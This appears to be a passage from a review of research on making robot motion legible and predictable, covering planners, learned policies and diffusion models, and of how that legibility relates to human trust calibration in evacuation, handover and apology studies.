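Robots that are easy to read also give information away. Yammanuru and colleagues note that a robot may need to show its destination to trusted observers while hiding it from untrustworthy ones. In their simulations, when both kinds of observer could see the same area, misleading the untrustworthy one also made the robot less legible to the trusted one. People may also take advantage of a vehicle they know will stop.

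### What legibility costs among moving people

Bastarache and colleagues measured the extra distance a robot travels to avoid another agent in two simulated encounters, with 100 variations of each. The robot and the other agent were on a collision course in the head-on encounter, but would have missed each other anyway in the offset one. The straight route was about 6 metres long. The table compares their planner with Social Momentum and with ORCA, a common method that changes course as little as possible.

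| Planner | Extra distance, head-on | Closest approach, head-on | Extra distance, offset | Closest approach, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.09 m | 0.06 m | 0.08 m | 0.66 m |
| Social Momentum | 0.20 m | 0.26 m | 0.14 m | 0.96 m |
| Bastarache and colleagues' planner | 0.25 m | 0.36 m | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |

In the head-on encounter, the robot travelled 16 centimetres further with their planner than with ORCA and left 30 centimetres more room. In the offset encounter, where nobody needed a signal, it travelled only 1 centimetre further, while Social Momentum still made it take a detour.

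These are small losses for a clearer and safer pass. But the other agents either ignored the robot or followed ORCA, and neither kind inferred the robot's intent. The simulation therefore measures what the robot loses by signalling early, but not how much time the signal would save a person.

### How to set the weight

A designer could fix one weight for every situation, but the robot would then exaggerate when its goal was already obvious. Bastarache and colleagues instead let the weight depend on how ambiguous the encounter is. Their planner estimates how strongly an observer believes that the robot will pass on the left and on the right, and takes the difference, $\alpha$. The share of the weight that goes to predictability is

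$$p = \frac{\alpha + 0.02}{0.52}$$

with a maximum of 1, and the rest goes to legibility. When both sides seem equally likely, $\alpha$ is zero and legibility gets 96% of the weight. When one side leads by 0.2, legibility gets 58%. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the robot stops signalling and moves as people would expect. The 0.02 keeps a little weight on predictability even in the most ambiguous case, so that the robot never moves too strangely.

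In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) use a simpler switch. Their software draws an ellipse from the robot towards its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise, it takes the efficient path.

They tested the switch in simulation on a wheeled robot with two possible goals. On their efficiency scale, 0 is the least efficient training example and 1 the most efficient. In ambiguous scenes, the ordinary policy scored 0.77, the switching policy 0.47 and an always-legible policy 0.02. In clear scenes, the switching policy was the most efficient, at 0.85, while the always-legible policy scored −0.07, worse than any of the training examples. Switching therefore avoided most of the efficiency loss in scenes where legible motion would have helped little. However,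 the researchers measured legibility by the robot's distance from the wrong goal, and no people watched the robot.

A limit on the added cost is easier to explain to whoever pays for the robot. Geldenbott and Leung give it an "inconvenience budget", which caps how much worse its path may be than the path it would take if nobody were there:

$$\frac{c(\xi) - c(\xi_{\text{ideal}})}{c(\xi_{\text{ideal}})} \le \beta$$

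Here $c$ is a measure of inconvenience that the designer chooses. In their main tests, $\beta$ was 0.2. If $c$ were path length, this 20% limit would allow the one-unit swing in the two-cup example (9% longer) but not the two-unit swing (22% longer). Their measure also counts how far the robot still is from its goal, so a robot that freezes eventually reaches the limit too and can't give way indefinitely.

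The weight should also depend on the person's attention, if the robot can detect it. It should rise as her attention falls, because she then needs a larger swing, and drop to zero once she stops watching. A distracted person may also make the robot work harder, whatever the weight is set to. In Goyal and colleagues' trials, the robot's average acceleration was 1.70 metres per second squared beside distracted people and 1.34 beside attentive ones.

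How expressive a robot's motion should be also depends on the task. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* presents a model with adjustable expressiveness, which a designer could increase for cooperative work and reduce when time is short.

In a crowd, the designer also has to decide whose understanding counts. Adding up how legible a movement is to each person could favour one that is clear to nine people and misleading to the tenth, who may be the one about to walk into the robot. Bastarache and colleagues score each movement by its legibility to the agent it serves worst, and choose the movement with the highest score. This protects the tenth person but could also send the robot on a detour for somebody who is looking the other way. Their planner counts only agents the robot is about to meet, which removes some of these detours, but it doesn't check whether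 those agents are watching.

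## How can robots that learn their behaviour be trained to be easy to anticipate?

A planner can trade legibility against efficiency because an engineer has written both into a formula. Many newer robots have no such formula and instead run a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network that has learned from examples or by trial and error. To make such a robot easier to anticipate, developers have to change its examples, its reward, or the way it picks each movement.

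### Why learned behaviour is harder to anticipate

People expect a machine to take an efficient route to its goal, and a planner that minimises a cost function usually does. A policy trained on demonstrations copies whatever its demonstrators did, including their detours and habits, and nobody has written down a cost function that explains the result. Reinforcement learning uses a written reward, but that reward usually covers only the task. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, point out that this training gives a robot no reward for following paths that are easy to predict. Many training methods also push the robot to vary its actions so that it explores.

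There are often several good ways to do a job. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a jug and half round the right, a policy that reproduces both routes may go left one day and right the next. Someone who has only seen the robot go left may have her hand in the way when it goes right.

In unfamiliar conditions, such as a blocked camera, a policy may do something that was not in any demonstration. Pagliarani and colleagues want developers to give the robot a simple, recognisable fallback for conditions outside the tested range. A software update can also replace the whole policy overnight, so people's experience of the old one no longer applies.

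### Picking out the clearest demonstrations

Variety in the demonstrations can also help. If some demonstrators happened to swing wide, the data already contain legible movements, and the policy only has to favour them. In *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), Bronars, Cheng and Xu did this with a diffusion policy, which turns random numbers into a movement in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates how much of the current version is noise, and the program removes some of it. The network takes the goal as an input, so its estimate differs for each cup. The researchers sometimes blank out the goal during training, so the network also learns to make an estimate without one.

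To produce a legible movement, the program combines three of these estimates:

$$\bar\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(g^*) - \alpha w\,\epsilon(g^-) - (1-\alpha)\,w\,\epsilon(\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon(g^*)$ is the estimate for the true goal, $\epsilon(g^-)$ for the rival goal, and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ for no goal. The weight $w$ sets how strong the push is, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it is directed away from the rival. With $w = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the result is the estimate for the right-hand cup plus five times the difference between the two cups' estimates. The program therefore exaggerates whatever differs between the two estimates and leaves unchanged whatever they share, such as moving forward. Nobody has to label the demonstrations or write a cost function, but someone has to specify the rival goal.

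A large $w$ can also drive the arm into positions the demonstrations never covered, and Bronars and colleagues found that the arm often could not recover. They therefore shrink $w$ after each short sequence of actions. In one task it starts at 7.5 and halves each time, which also puts most of the exaggeration at the start, where it is most useful.

Legibility Diffuser, a robot policy, learned from 200 demonstrations in which people steered a simulated arm to one of two neighbouring blocks. The legibility score measured the arm's distance from the wrong block, and early moments were weighted more heavily. The least legible demonstration scored 0 and the most legible scored 1. The demonstrations averaged 0.45, an ordinary diffusion policy scored 0.77 and Legibility Diffuser scored 1.14. Both policies always reached the right block. On a real arm, the ordinary policy scored 0.42 and Legibility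 Diffuser scored 0.68, and both had a 97% success rate.

A simulated kitchen task showed that Legibility Diffuser can only select clear movements from its demonstrations, not invent new ones. The robot had a list of objects to move, and a rival list differed by one object, so a legible robot would move that object early. But the demonstrators had always worked through the objects in the same order. When the distinguishing object came first in that order, the method scored 0.86. When it came near the end, the method scored 0.26, the same as the demonstrations' average, though a robot that went straight to the object would have scored 0.73.

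Jacquet Crétides and colleagues, whose robot switches to legible movement only in ambiguous scenes, select their demonstrations more directly. They trained a policy on 200 computer-generated movements and froze it. They then trained one small add-on network on the most legible fifth of the movements and another on the most efficient fifth. In ambiguous driving scenes, the legible add-on raised the distance-based score from 0.42 to 0.64, while their reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser reached 0.85. Developers can remove the add-on to get the old behaviour back. However, the model took about five seconds to generate a movement, with or without the add-on, which is too slow if a person nearby changes her mind.

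Neither team tested its robot's movements on people, and distance from the wrong goal can't distinguish a helpful swing from a baffling one.

### Adjusting how much a movement gives away

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, from October 2025, replaces the single "most legible" movement with a dial that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). The researchers generated a wide variety of curves to each goal and scored every point on them by how strongly it suggests the true goal:

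$$P(g^* \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid g^*)}{\sum_{g} P(x \mid g)}$$

Here $P(x \mid g)$ is a bell curve centred on goal $g$, so a hand at point $x$ counts as evidence for whichever goal is nearer. A whole curve's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with early points weighted most. The researchers ranked the curves by score and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1. They then trained one diffusion model to draw a rough path for any requested rank and a second to turn that path into arm movements.

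At the top setting, the simulated arm stayed about as far from the wrong block as it did with Legibility Diffuser (3.88 versus 3.85 on the researchers' scale, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion policy). As the researchers lowered the setting, the arm's movements became steadily less clear, but it still reached its goal.

The dial's labels overstate what it measures. In the two-cup example, the formula depends only on how far to the right the hand is, so wider swings always score higher, as they did under the 2013 formula. Only the range of curves in the training data limits the swings. The researchers also label the setting 0 as the most predictable, but 0 is the middle of the legibility ranking, and people may not expect the path that falls there.

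*Legible Shared Autonomy*, from June 2026, scores single actions for an arm that a user partly steers. To balance that score against progress, the robot chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\left[\log \pi_H(a \mid g^*) - \log \max_{g \neq g^*} \pi_H(a \mid g)\right] + Q(a)$$

The term in brackets is the score, a log-likelihood ratio. In it, $\pi_H(a \mid g)$ is how likely a user heading for goal $g$ would be to make that movement. $Q$ is the negative of the remaining distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clarity. In the two-cup example, a sideways first step scores 0.36 higher than a straight one but leaves the hand 0.47 units further from cup B. The real robot compares a cone of directions, but if it had only those two options, it would step sideways once $\lambda$ exceeded about 1.3.

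The user's input starts with a weight of 60%, which falls towards 20% as the robot gets closer to the goal and more confident about it. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. In the screen test, people said the robot had understood them in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance and 96% with medium legibility.

Because this method involves no training, it could be useful for robots that learn their behaviour. A program could apply the same test to several actions proposed by a learned policy and pick the clearest. The researchers did not try this, and it would work only if the policy proposed at least one clear action.

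### Rewarding a robot for being understood

In reinforcement learning, developers can put the observer into the reward. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, first train an ordinary policy, which gives the program an idea of how likely each action is under each goal. They then train a second policy with the reward

$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a) = P(g^* \mid x, a)$$

This is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing action $a$ in situation $x$. Suppose a robot heading for cup B would take a certain action 60% of the time, and a robot heading for cup A would take it 20% of the time. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, an observer who saw the action would assign cup B a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The calculation ignores the robot's earlier actions, which keeps it quick but leaves out evidence a person would use.

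They tested it on simulated pairs of agents collecting six items of food on a grid. Each item needed both agents, but only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. Over 250 runs at each of seven grid sizes, pairs with a legible leader needed the same number of steps as pairs with an ordinary leader, or fewer. The follower was a program that applied Bayes' rule, much as the leader's reward assumes. The experiment therefore shows how much a legible leader can help a follower that reasons as expected, but people may reason differently.

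A reward based on destinations does not suit a job such as wiping a table, which has no single end point. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) instead compares whole policies and penalises actions that would be likely under a different one. In its simulations, agents learned to favour cells of one colour on a grid, and the researchers expected the penalty to keep each agent away from cells of the colours that other agents favoured.

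A more general framework is the observer-aware Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward. In the observer-aware version, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, the reward depends on what somebody watching believes. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend it to observers who see only part of what happens. Changing the reward produces different properties:

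| Property | What the observer tries to work out | What the robot is penalised for at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Which goal the robot has | The gap between her belief and certainty about the true goal |
| Explicability | Whether the behaviour has a purpose | Her belief that the robot is acting at random |
| Predictability | The robot's next action or position | The chance that her best guess is wrong |

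The office robot with two equally short corridors to the printer illustrates the last row. At the junction, the observer's best guess about which corridor the robot will take is wrong half the time, so the penalty is 0.5. A route without such a choice would avoid the penalty and might be worth taking even if it were slightly longer. Because the model includes what the observer can see, the robot can also choose a route where she will see it.

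This generality makes the problem much harder. The program has to track what the observer believes as well as where the robot is, and a belief can take infinitely many values. The program also relies on assumptions about what the observer can see and which reward she thinks the robot is pursuing. If the assumption about the reward is wrong, the robot will learn to be clear to an observer whose expectations differ from hers.

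### Regular behaviour can still surprise people

Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave the observer out and train the robot to behave more regularly. Their method looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] - k\,\bar h^{\pi}$$

The first part is the usual objective, the expected total of the rewards $R_t$, with later rewards counting less because $\gamma$ is below 1. The second part subtracts the entropy rate $\bar h^{\pi}$ times a weight $k$. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about what comes next, given everything so far. A robot that turns left or right with equal probability at every junction has an entropy rate of 1 bit per junction. The rate is 0.47 bits if it turns left nine times out of ten, and zero if it always turns left.

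During training, a separate model learns to predict the next state, and the robot is penalised for actions whose outcomes that model predicts badly. This steers the robot towards parts of its task where less can vary. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state and minimises this penalty, it provably also has the lowest possible entropy rate.

The results in simulated driving were mixed from a human point of view. On a highway, even a light penalty made the car drive about 9% slower and stop overtaking, which most people would find easier to anticipate. The car earned less reward per step, because the reward favours speed, but its runs lasted longer and its total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.1. At a roundabout, the car learned to hold a constant high speed and get through as fast as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty. Its behaviour became more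 regular, but a driver waiting to join might well have expected it to slow down.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues define a predictable agent as one whose next state standard inference algorithms can easily predict from its past. But an algorithm can study thousands of past runs, while a pedestrian meeting a robot for the first time has only general expectations about machines. An arm that makes the same odd twist on every reach is fully predictable by this definition, with an entropy rate of zero, yet it can still startle someone who hasn't seen it before.

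Seeing a robot's movements repeatedly doesn't always make them easy to anticipate, as Dragan and Srinivasa found with a less natural style of movement. Irregular behaviour can also be easy to anticipate. A robot that passes people on the left half the time and on the right half the time is easy to walk past if it shows early which side it has chosen. Regularity matters mainly because people can't learn a pattern that keeps changing, but it doesn't ensure that they will recognise the pattern or learn what they need to know from it.

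### Learning what people expect

The October 2026 proposal by Pagliarani and colleagues to measure people's expectations, instead of assuming them, could also guide training. Researchers would fit a distribution, $\hat p^{\,D}_H$, to the movements that people demonstrate or approve for a goal $g^*$ in a situation $s$, and a model, $\hat q_H$, of the chance that a movement $\xi$ goes ahead without anyone stopping or correcting it. Multiplying the two gives the refined estimate:

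$$\hat p^{\,D,I}_H(\xi \mid g^*, s) \propto \hat p^{\,D}_H(\xi \mid g^*, s)\;\hat q_H(\text{no intervention} \mid \xi, g^*, s)$$

Suppose 60% of demonstrations reach straight for the cup, 30% curve round the side and 10% come over the top. When the robot makes these movements, people let each of the first two go ahead 90% of the time, but the third only 30% of the time. Multiplying each movement's share by how often people allow it, then rescaling the results to total 100%, gives 64%, 32% and 4%. The share for the movement over the top falls by more than half because people don't seem to like it from a robot, even though some demonstrated it.

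The corrections help because full demonstrations take a lot of work, and a person's arm may not move like the robot's. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that hands cups to hospital patients. They suggest a reward that favours predictable movement when the robot's prediction of what the person will do is uncertain, and speed when the prediction is more certain and the robot has enough room.

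Training could require a lot of data. For a home robot with 10 tasks and 20 kinds of situation for each, 30 demonstrations of every combination would total 6,000. A good model could fill some gaps from similar situations, but researchers would need to include both patients and visitors, who might expect different things. They would also need to record uneventful runs as carefully as interventions.

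Interventions are the less reliable half of the data. A person may predict a robot's path exactly and still stop it because it is about to break a glass. She may also let a surprising movement go ahead because she wasn't looking, was afraid to touch the arm, or assumed the movement was correct. The model would count her failure to intervene as evidence that she expected the movement. Bystanders hardly ever intervene, so the data would contain little information about their expectations.

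The same distribution could in principle provide a legibility score, through Bayes' rule. But legible movements are often exaggerated, and few people would demonstrate an exaggerated reach when they already know the goal. If one demonstration in a thousand swings wide for the right-hand cup and none does for the left, the model has almost no data for judging which cup a wide swing indicates. The estimate is therefore likely to be least reliable for the movements that would be most useful to a legible robot.

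### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Developers train them on large collections of robot data so that a single model can do many tasks. They are obvious candidates for these methods, but searches of research preprints up to late 2026 found none that anyone had trained to be legible to people nearby or tested for legibility. Companies may have done unpublished work on this.

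The closest research is on models that output information about themselves. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) note that an operator can't tell from a small movement alone whether it is a normal approach, a correction after a missed grasp, or a wobble. Their model therefore outputs three signals along with its actions: an estimate of its progress, the movement it plans up to the next significant event (such as closing the gripper), and its uncertainty about its current command.

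The model was trained on more than 20,000 hours of real robot data, including over 1,000 hours of failures. It succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on seven real tasks, compared with 50.7% for a leading rival. In a smaller trial, training with the three signals from the start raised the success rate from 63.6% to 79.6%, so openness did not reduce performance. In tests on recorded data, the model's signals warned of a failure 1.54 seconds ahead on average.

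These signals are numbers inside a computer, though, so a person in the room would benefit only if the robot turned them into a light, a sound or a change in its movement. Lou and colleagues evaluated the signals against recorded robot data, not against what people understood. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) studies the reverse problem of how people phrase requests to robots. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, calls for behaviour that matches human expectations, but its example is a system of visual prompts that people can read and edit.

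Existing methods for steering a trained model without retraining it could also be used to make robots more legible. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists many such methods, including sketched paths, physical corrections and energy fields. According to *Cue the Flow* (2026), they typically steer towards the task, safety or a constraint set by the user. To steer towards legibility, a program could, for example, compute the model's output for "pick up the right-hand cup" and for "pick up the left-hand cup", then exaggerate the difference, as Legibility Diffuser does with goals.

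That would fail if the instruction made little difference to the model's output, and there is some evidence that this can happen. *LangForce* (2026) reports a test on 24 simulated tasks in which a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for one that received them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the picture alone was almost enough to identify the task. If a model has learned to act on the picture, there is little difference to exaggerate. It would also create a more basic problem for users, because predictability assumes that somebody who knows the goal can work out the movement. If the robot does whatever the scene suggests, a user who knows what she asked for is less able to predict its movement than she thinks.

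### When an update changes the robot

Developers change a robot's behaviour after people have learned to anticipate it. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a learned policy may improve while the user's expectations are still based on her first sessions with the robot. Suppose an arm always pauses before it hands a part to a co-worker, and after a month he times his own work by the pause. An update removes the pause to save a second on each part, and on the first morning the part arrives before his hand is clear. A penalty on the entropy rate would not reflect this change, because the entropy rate describes one fixed policy and each version may be perfectly regular.

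None of the training methods above penalises a new version for behaving differently from the old one. Freezing the main policy and adding small networks, as Jacquet Crétides and colleagues do, limits how much can change, but only until someone replaces the main policy. Before releasing a new version, developers could also ask people who know the current one what they expect the robot to do, and score the new version against their answers. They could still release an update that scored low, but they would know which movements people need to see again before working close to the robot.

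A robot that keeps learning on the job changes without any release date. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched simulated robots at different stages of training. Their ratings of how fast the robots were learning followed the real learning curves, but some of them concluded that the robot had no goal. Users can get a notice or a demonstration when a robot's behaviour changes. But when a company changes the driving style of a whole fleet, as Waymo has, the change also affects cyclists and pedestrians who never agreed to it and first learn of it when they encounter the cars on the road.

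## Does being able to read a robot lead people to trust it the right amount?

People can tell from a robot's legible movement what it is trying to do, but not whether it will succeed. Someone working beside a robot needs to know both. A person making tea with a robot can start on her ingredients when she sees its arm reaching for the right-hand cup, but if the gripper drops one wet cup in ten, she should also keep her hand out from under the cup.

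Trust calibration is how well the amount people rely on a machine matches how reliable it is in a given situation. Overtrust is relying on it more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust is relying on it less.

| | The robot is reliable in this situation | The robot is unreliable in this situation |
|---|---|---|
| **The person relies on it** | Good match: she gets on with her own work | Overtrust: nobody is ready when it fails |
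| **The person does not rely on it** | Undertrust: she checks or repeats work it would have done well | Good match: she watches it or does the job herself |

### Why more trust is not the aim

A designer who only tries to raise trust will help some people who trust too little but lead others to trust too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about facial recognition and biometric payments. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign and recommend moderate to high trust as a general aim. The right amount of trust in a robot, however, also depends on how serious a failure would be.

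Suppose a robot hands out cups on a hospital ward. A nurse can prevent any spill by watching, which takes six seconds per cup, and an unwatched spill takes her a minute to clean up. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time and she doesn't watch, she spends an average of three seconds per cup cleaning up, so she should leave it alone. If it succeeds 80% of the time, that average rises to 12 seconds, so she should watch. The two choices take equal time at a 90% success rate. If the cups hold scalding tea and she considers a spill as bad as losing an hour, that threshold rises to about 99.8%, and she should watch the robot at either success rate.

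Trusting a robot too little also causes problems. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. The soldiers may have been right to distrust it if those faults remained, but if engineers had fixed them, the soldiers had no way to find out without using the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues call undertrust self-reinforcing because people who avoid a robot never discover what it can do.

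Average trust can also look right when people's judgement is poor. Suppose one robot succeeds at 60% of its grasps and another at 90%, and a user expects 75% from both. Her average is right, but she will rely too much on the worse robot and too little on the better one. Pagliarani and colleagues use two terms from earlier research on automation to describe the judgement she needs. Resolution is whether her trust differs between more and less capable robots. Specificity is whether it depends on the task, so that she doesn't assume a robot that grasps well will also hand things over safely.

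### Knowing the goal without knowing the ability

The observer model behind legible movement estimates which cup a robot is reaching for, on the assumption that the robot will reach it. The model has no term for the robot's ability, so a planner could produce a very clear reach for a cup that the gripper is too weak to hold.

Clear movement might make people overrate a robot. People often take hesitation as a sign of difficulty, and a planner that replaces a hesitant reach with a sweeping one removes that sign. Xu and colleagues (2023) combined studies of social robots and found that facial expressions and movements can have medium to large effects on trust. However, these were lifelike social cues in general, so the findings may not apply to a robot arm's sweeping reach.

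The experiments on legible movement offer little evidence that being able to read a robot leads people to trust it the right amount. In the hallway trials, people rated the robot that signalled a fixed side no more competent than the one that gave no signal. In the tea study, trust did not differ significantly between the legible and predictable reaches. Neither experiment compared people's ratings with how often the robot failed, so we can't tell from them whether people's trust was justified.

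### Following a robot that had just got lost

The best-known experiment on overtrust used a robot whose intent was obvious. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a guide robot in a fire after seeing it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and circled twice.

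The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in had exit signs over it.

In the main comparison, all 26 people followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller variations. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and people still followed it. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited and three left by the marked exit, according to Robinette's count in R&D World.

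Everyone in the study understood where the robot was directing them. Any mistake they made was about whether it could guide them correctly, and making the robot more legible would not have prevented that.

It is debatable how wrong the participants were to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered by, so a sensible person might have looked for another way out. The people who headed for the blocked room are clearer cases of overtrust, but there were only a few. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers themselves suggested other explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

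Later work found that people follow robots less readily. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which either one robot led people all the way to an exit or a series of stationary robots directed them from one to the next. Some participants had seen a robot make a mistake beforehand, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

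| Share who followed the robot | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads the way, crowd runs the other way | 45% | Under 12% |
| Robots direct people in turn, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots direct people in turn, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the robot did lower trust here, particularly when the crowd also gave people a reason to doubt it. But these participants sat at a computer and were in no danger. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people in earlier virtual studies also refused to follow a faulty robot, and suggests that real danger may make overtrust more likely, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. Still, danger alone doesn't guarantee that people will follow a robot. In the only evacuation experiment by another group that Wagner knew of by 2021 that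 used a physical robot and human subjects, about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists what the original study left unexplained, including the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and how humanlike the robot looks. The researchers used virtual reality because staging a convincing emergency is difficult. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, using police-style lights and forceful gestures. These would help get people to follow a robot equally well whether or not it was going the right way.

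### What makes people trust a robot

Several teams have pooled results from many experiments to find out what trust depends on. Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which 10 reported usable correlations. Hancock's group updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) lists the newer figures. In the table, 0 means no relationship with trust and 1 means a perfect one.

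| Factor | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as personality or appearance | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| The person's abilities and character | 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| The team and the task | 0.11 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Kalluri gives two different totals for the studies in the 2021 analysis, so the newer figures need some caution. Performance ranks first in both years. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues found in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that performance matters most when users are unsure how reliable the robot is.

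People trust robots more when the robots work better, but even a strong correlation between trust and performance doesn't show that trust is calibrated. Suppose three robots succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and people expect them to succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The correlation is perfect, but people expect too much from the first two robots.

The figure for other attributes is more worrying, because a friendly face can raise trust without making a robot more reliable. In the experiments from the 2011 analysis, changing a robot's attributes also shifted trust, by about half a standard deviation across eight studies. Changing its performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations, but across only two studies. Kalluri groups transparency and predictability with humanlike features as attributes, so we can't tell from the 2021 figure how much of the effect comes from movement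 that people can easily anticipate.

### What an apology repairs

Robots that work among people will make mistakes, and designers have tried to win back trust by having them apologize. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, tracked people's trust through a series of successes and failures. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage.

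In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire after each event. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
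| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

Participants read a short description of the robot's abilities and limits before meeting it, and their average score was 65.3. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second.

Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. The apology didn't change the robot's ability, and participants seem to have partly recognised this. After the first apology, scores for warmth rose to the high 70s, while scores for competence reached only the low 60s. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology, but five people are too few to generalise from.

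Other evidence on apologies is mixed. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Esterwood and Robert's later meta-analysis, which covered 22 studies that included a comparison with no repair attempt, concluded that apologies often fall short. Kalluri also cites a 2023 experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations.

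People also care whether a robot failed because of an error or a deliberate choice. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite knowing the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired every aspect of trust, while explaining it as a choice restored belief in the partner's ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

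The lasting doubt after a deliberate choice seems well calibrated, because a robot with the same priorities would probably take the same risk again. Full recovery of trust after an error is harder to justify, because a robot that missed one threat may miss the next, even if it honestly admits the fault. Repairing trust improves calibration only if people had lost more trust than the failure warranted, or if somebody has fixed the problem.

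### Many good trials and one bad one

Trust tends to fall faster than it rises. According to Kalluri, the 2021 meta-analysis found that failures lower trust about one and a half times as much as successes raise it. Pagliarani and colleagues add that larger errors lower trust more, and that a run of errors lowers it most near the end of an interaction.

This can be rational. Suppose a co-worker thinks a robot arm either is sound and lunges once in 1,000 handovers, or has a hidden fault and lunges once in 20. A lunge is 50 times as likely from the faulty arm, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a fault by 50. A smooth handover is only slightly more likely from the sound arm (99.9% against 95%), so it would take about 78 of them to cancel out the one lunge.

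Surprise matters because a sound robot would hardly ever lunge. If a sound arm dropped a cup once in 25 handovers and a faulty one once in 20, a dropped cup would raise the odds of a fault by only a quarter. A person who knows the arm sometimes drops cups therefore has less reason to lose trust when it does.

Long experience can also lead to overtrust. If a robot fails on average once in 100 handovers, a user has a 60% chance of seeing no failure in the first 50. Pagliarani and colleagues are most concerned about this user, whose confidence grows with each uneventful handover while the robot's parts wear out. They note that first impressions depend heavily on appearance and novelty, whose influence fades over weeks. An hour-long study will capture those impressions but miss the complacency that may follow.

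### Whether people do what they say

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. Hancock and colleagues found in 2011 that researchers had measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people once, after a single interaction. People's answers can differ from their actions. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. Their ratings alone would have suggested that they had adjusted their trust.

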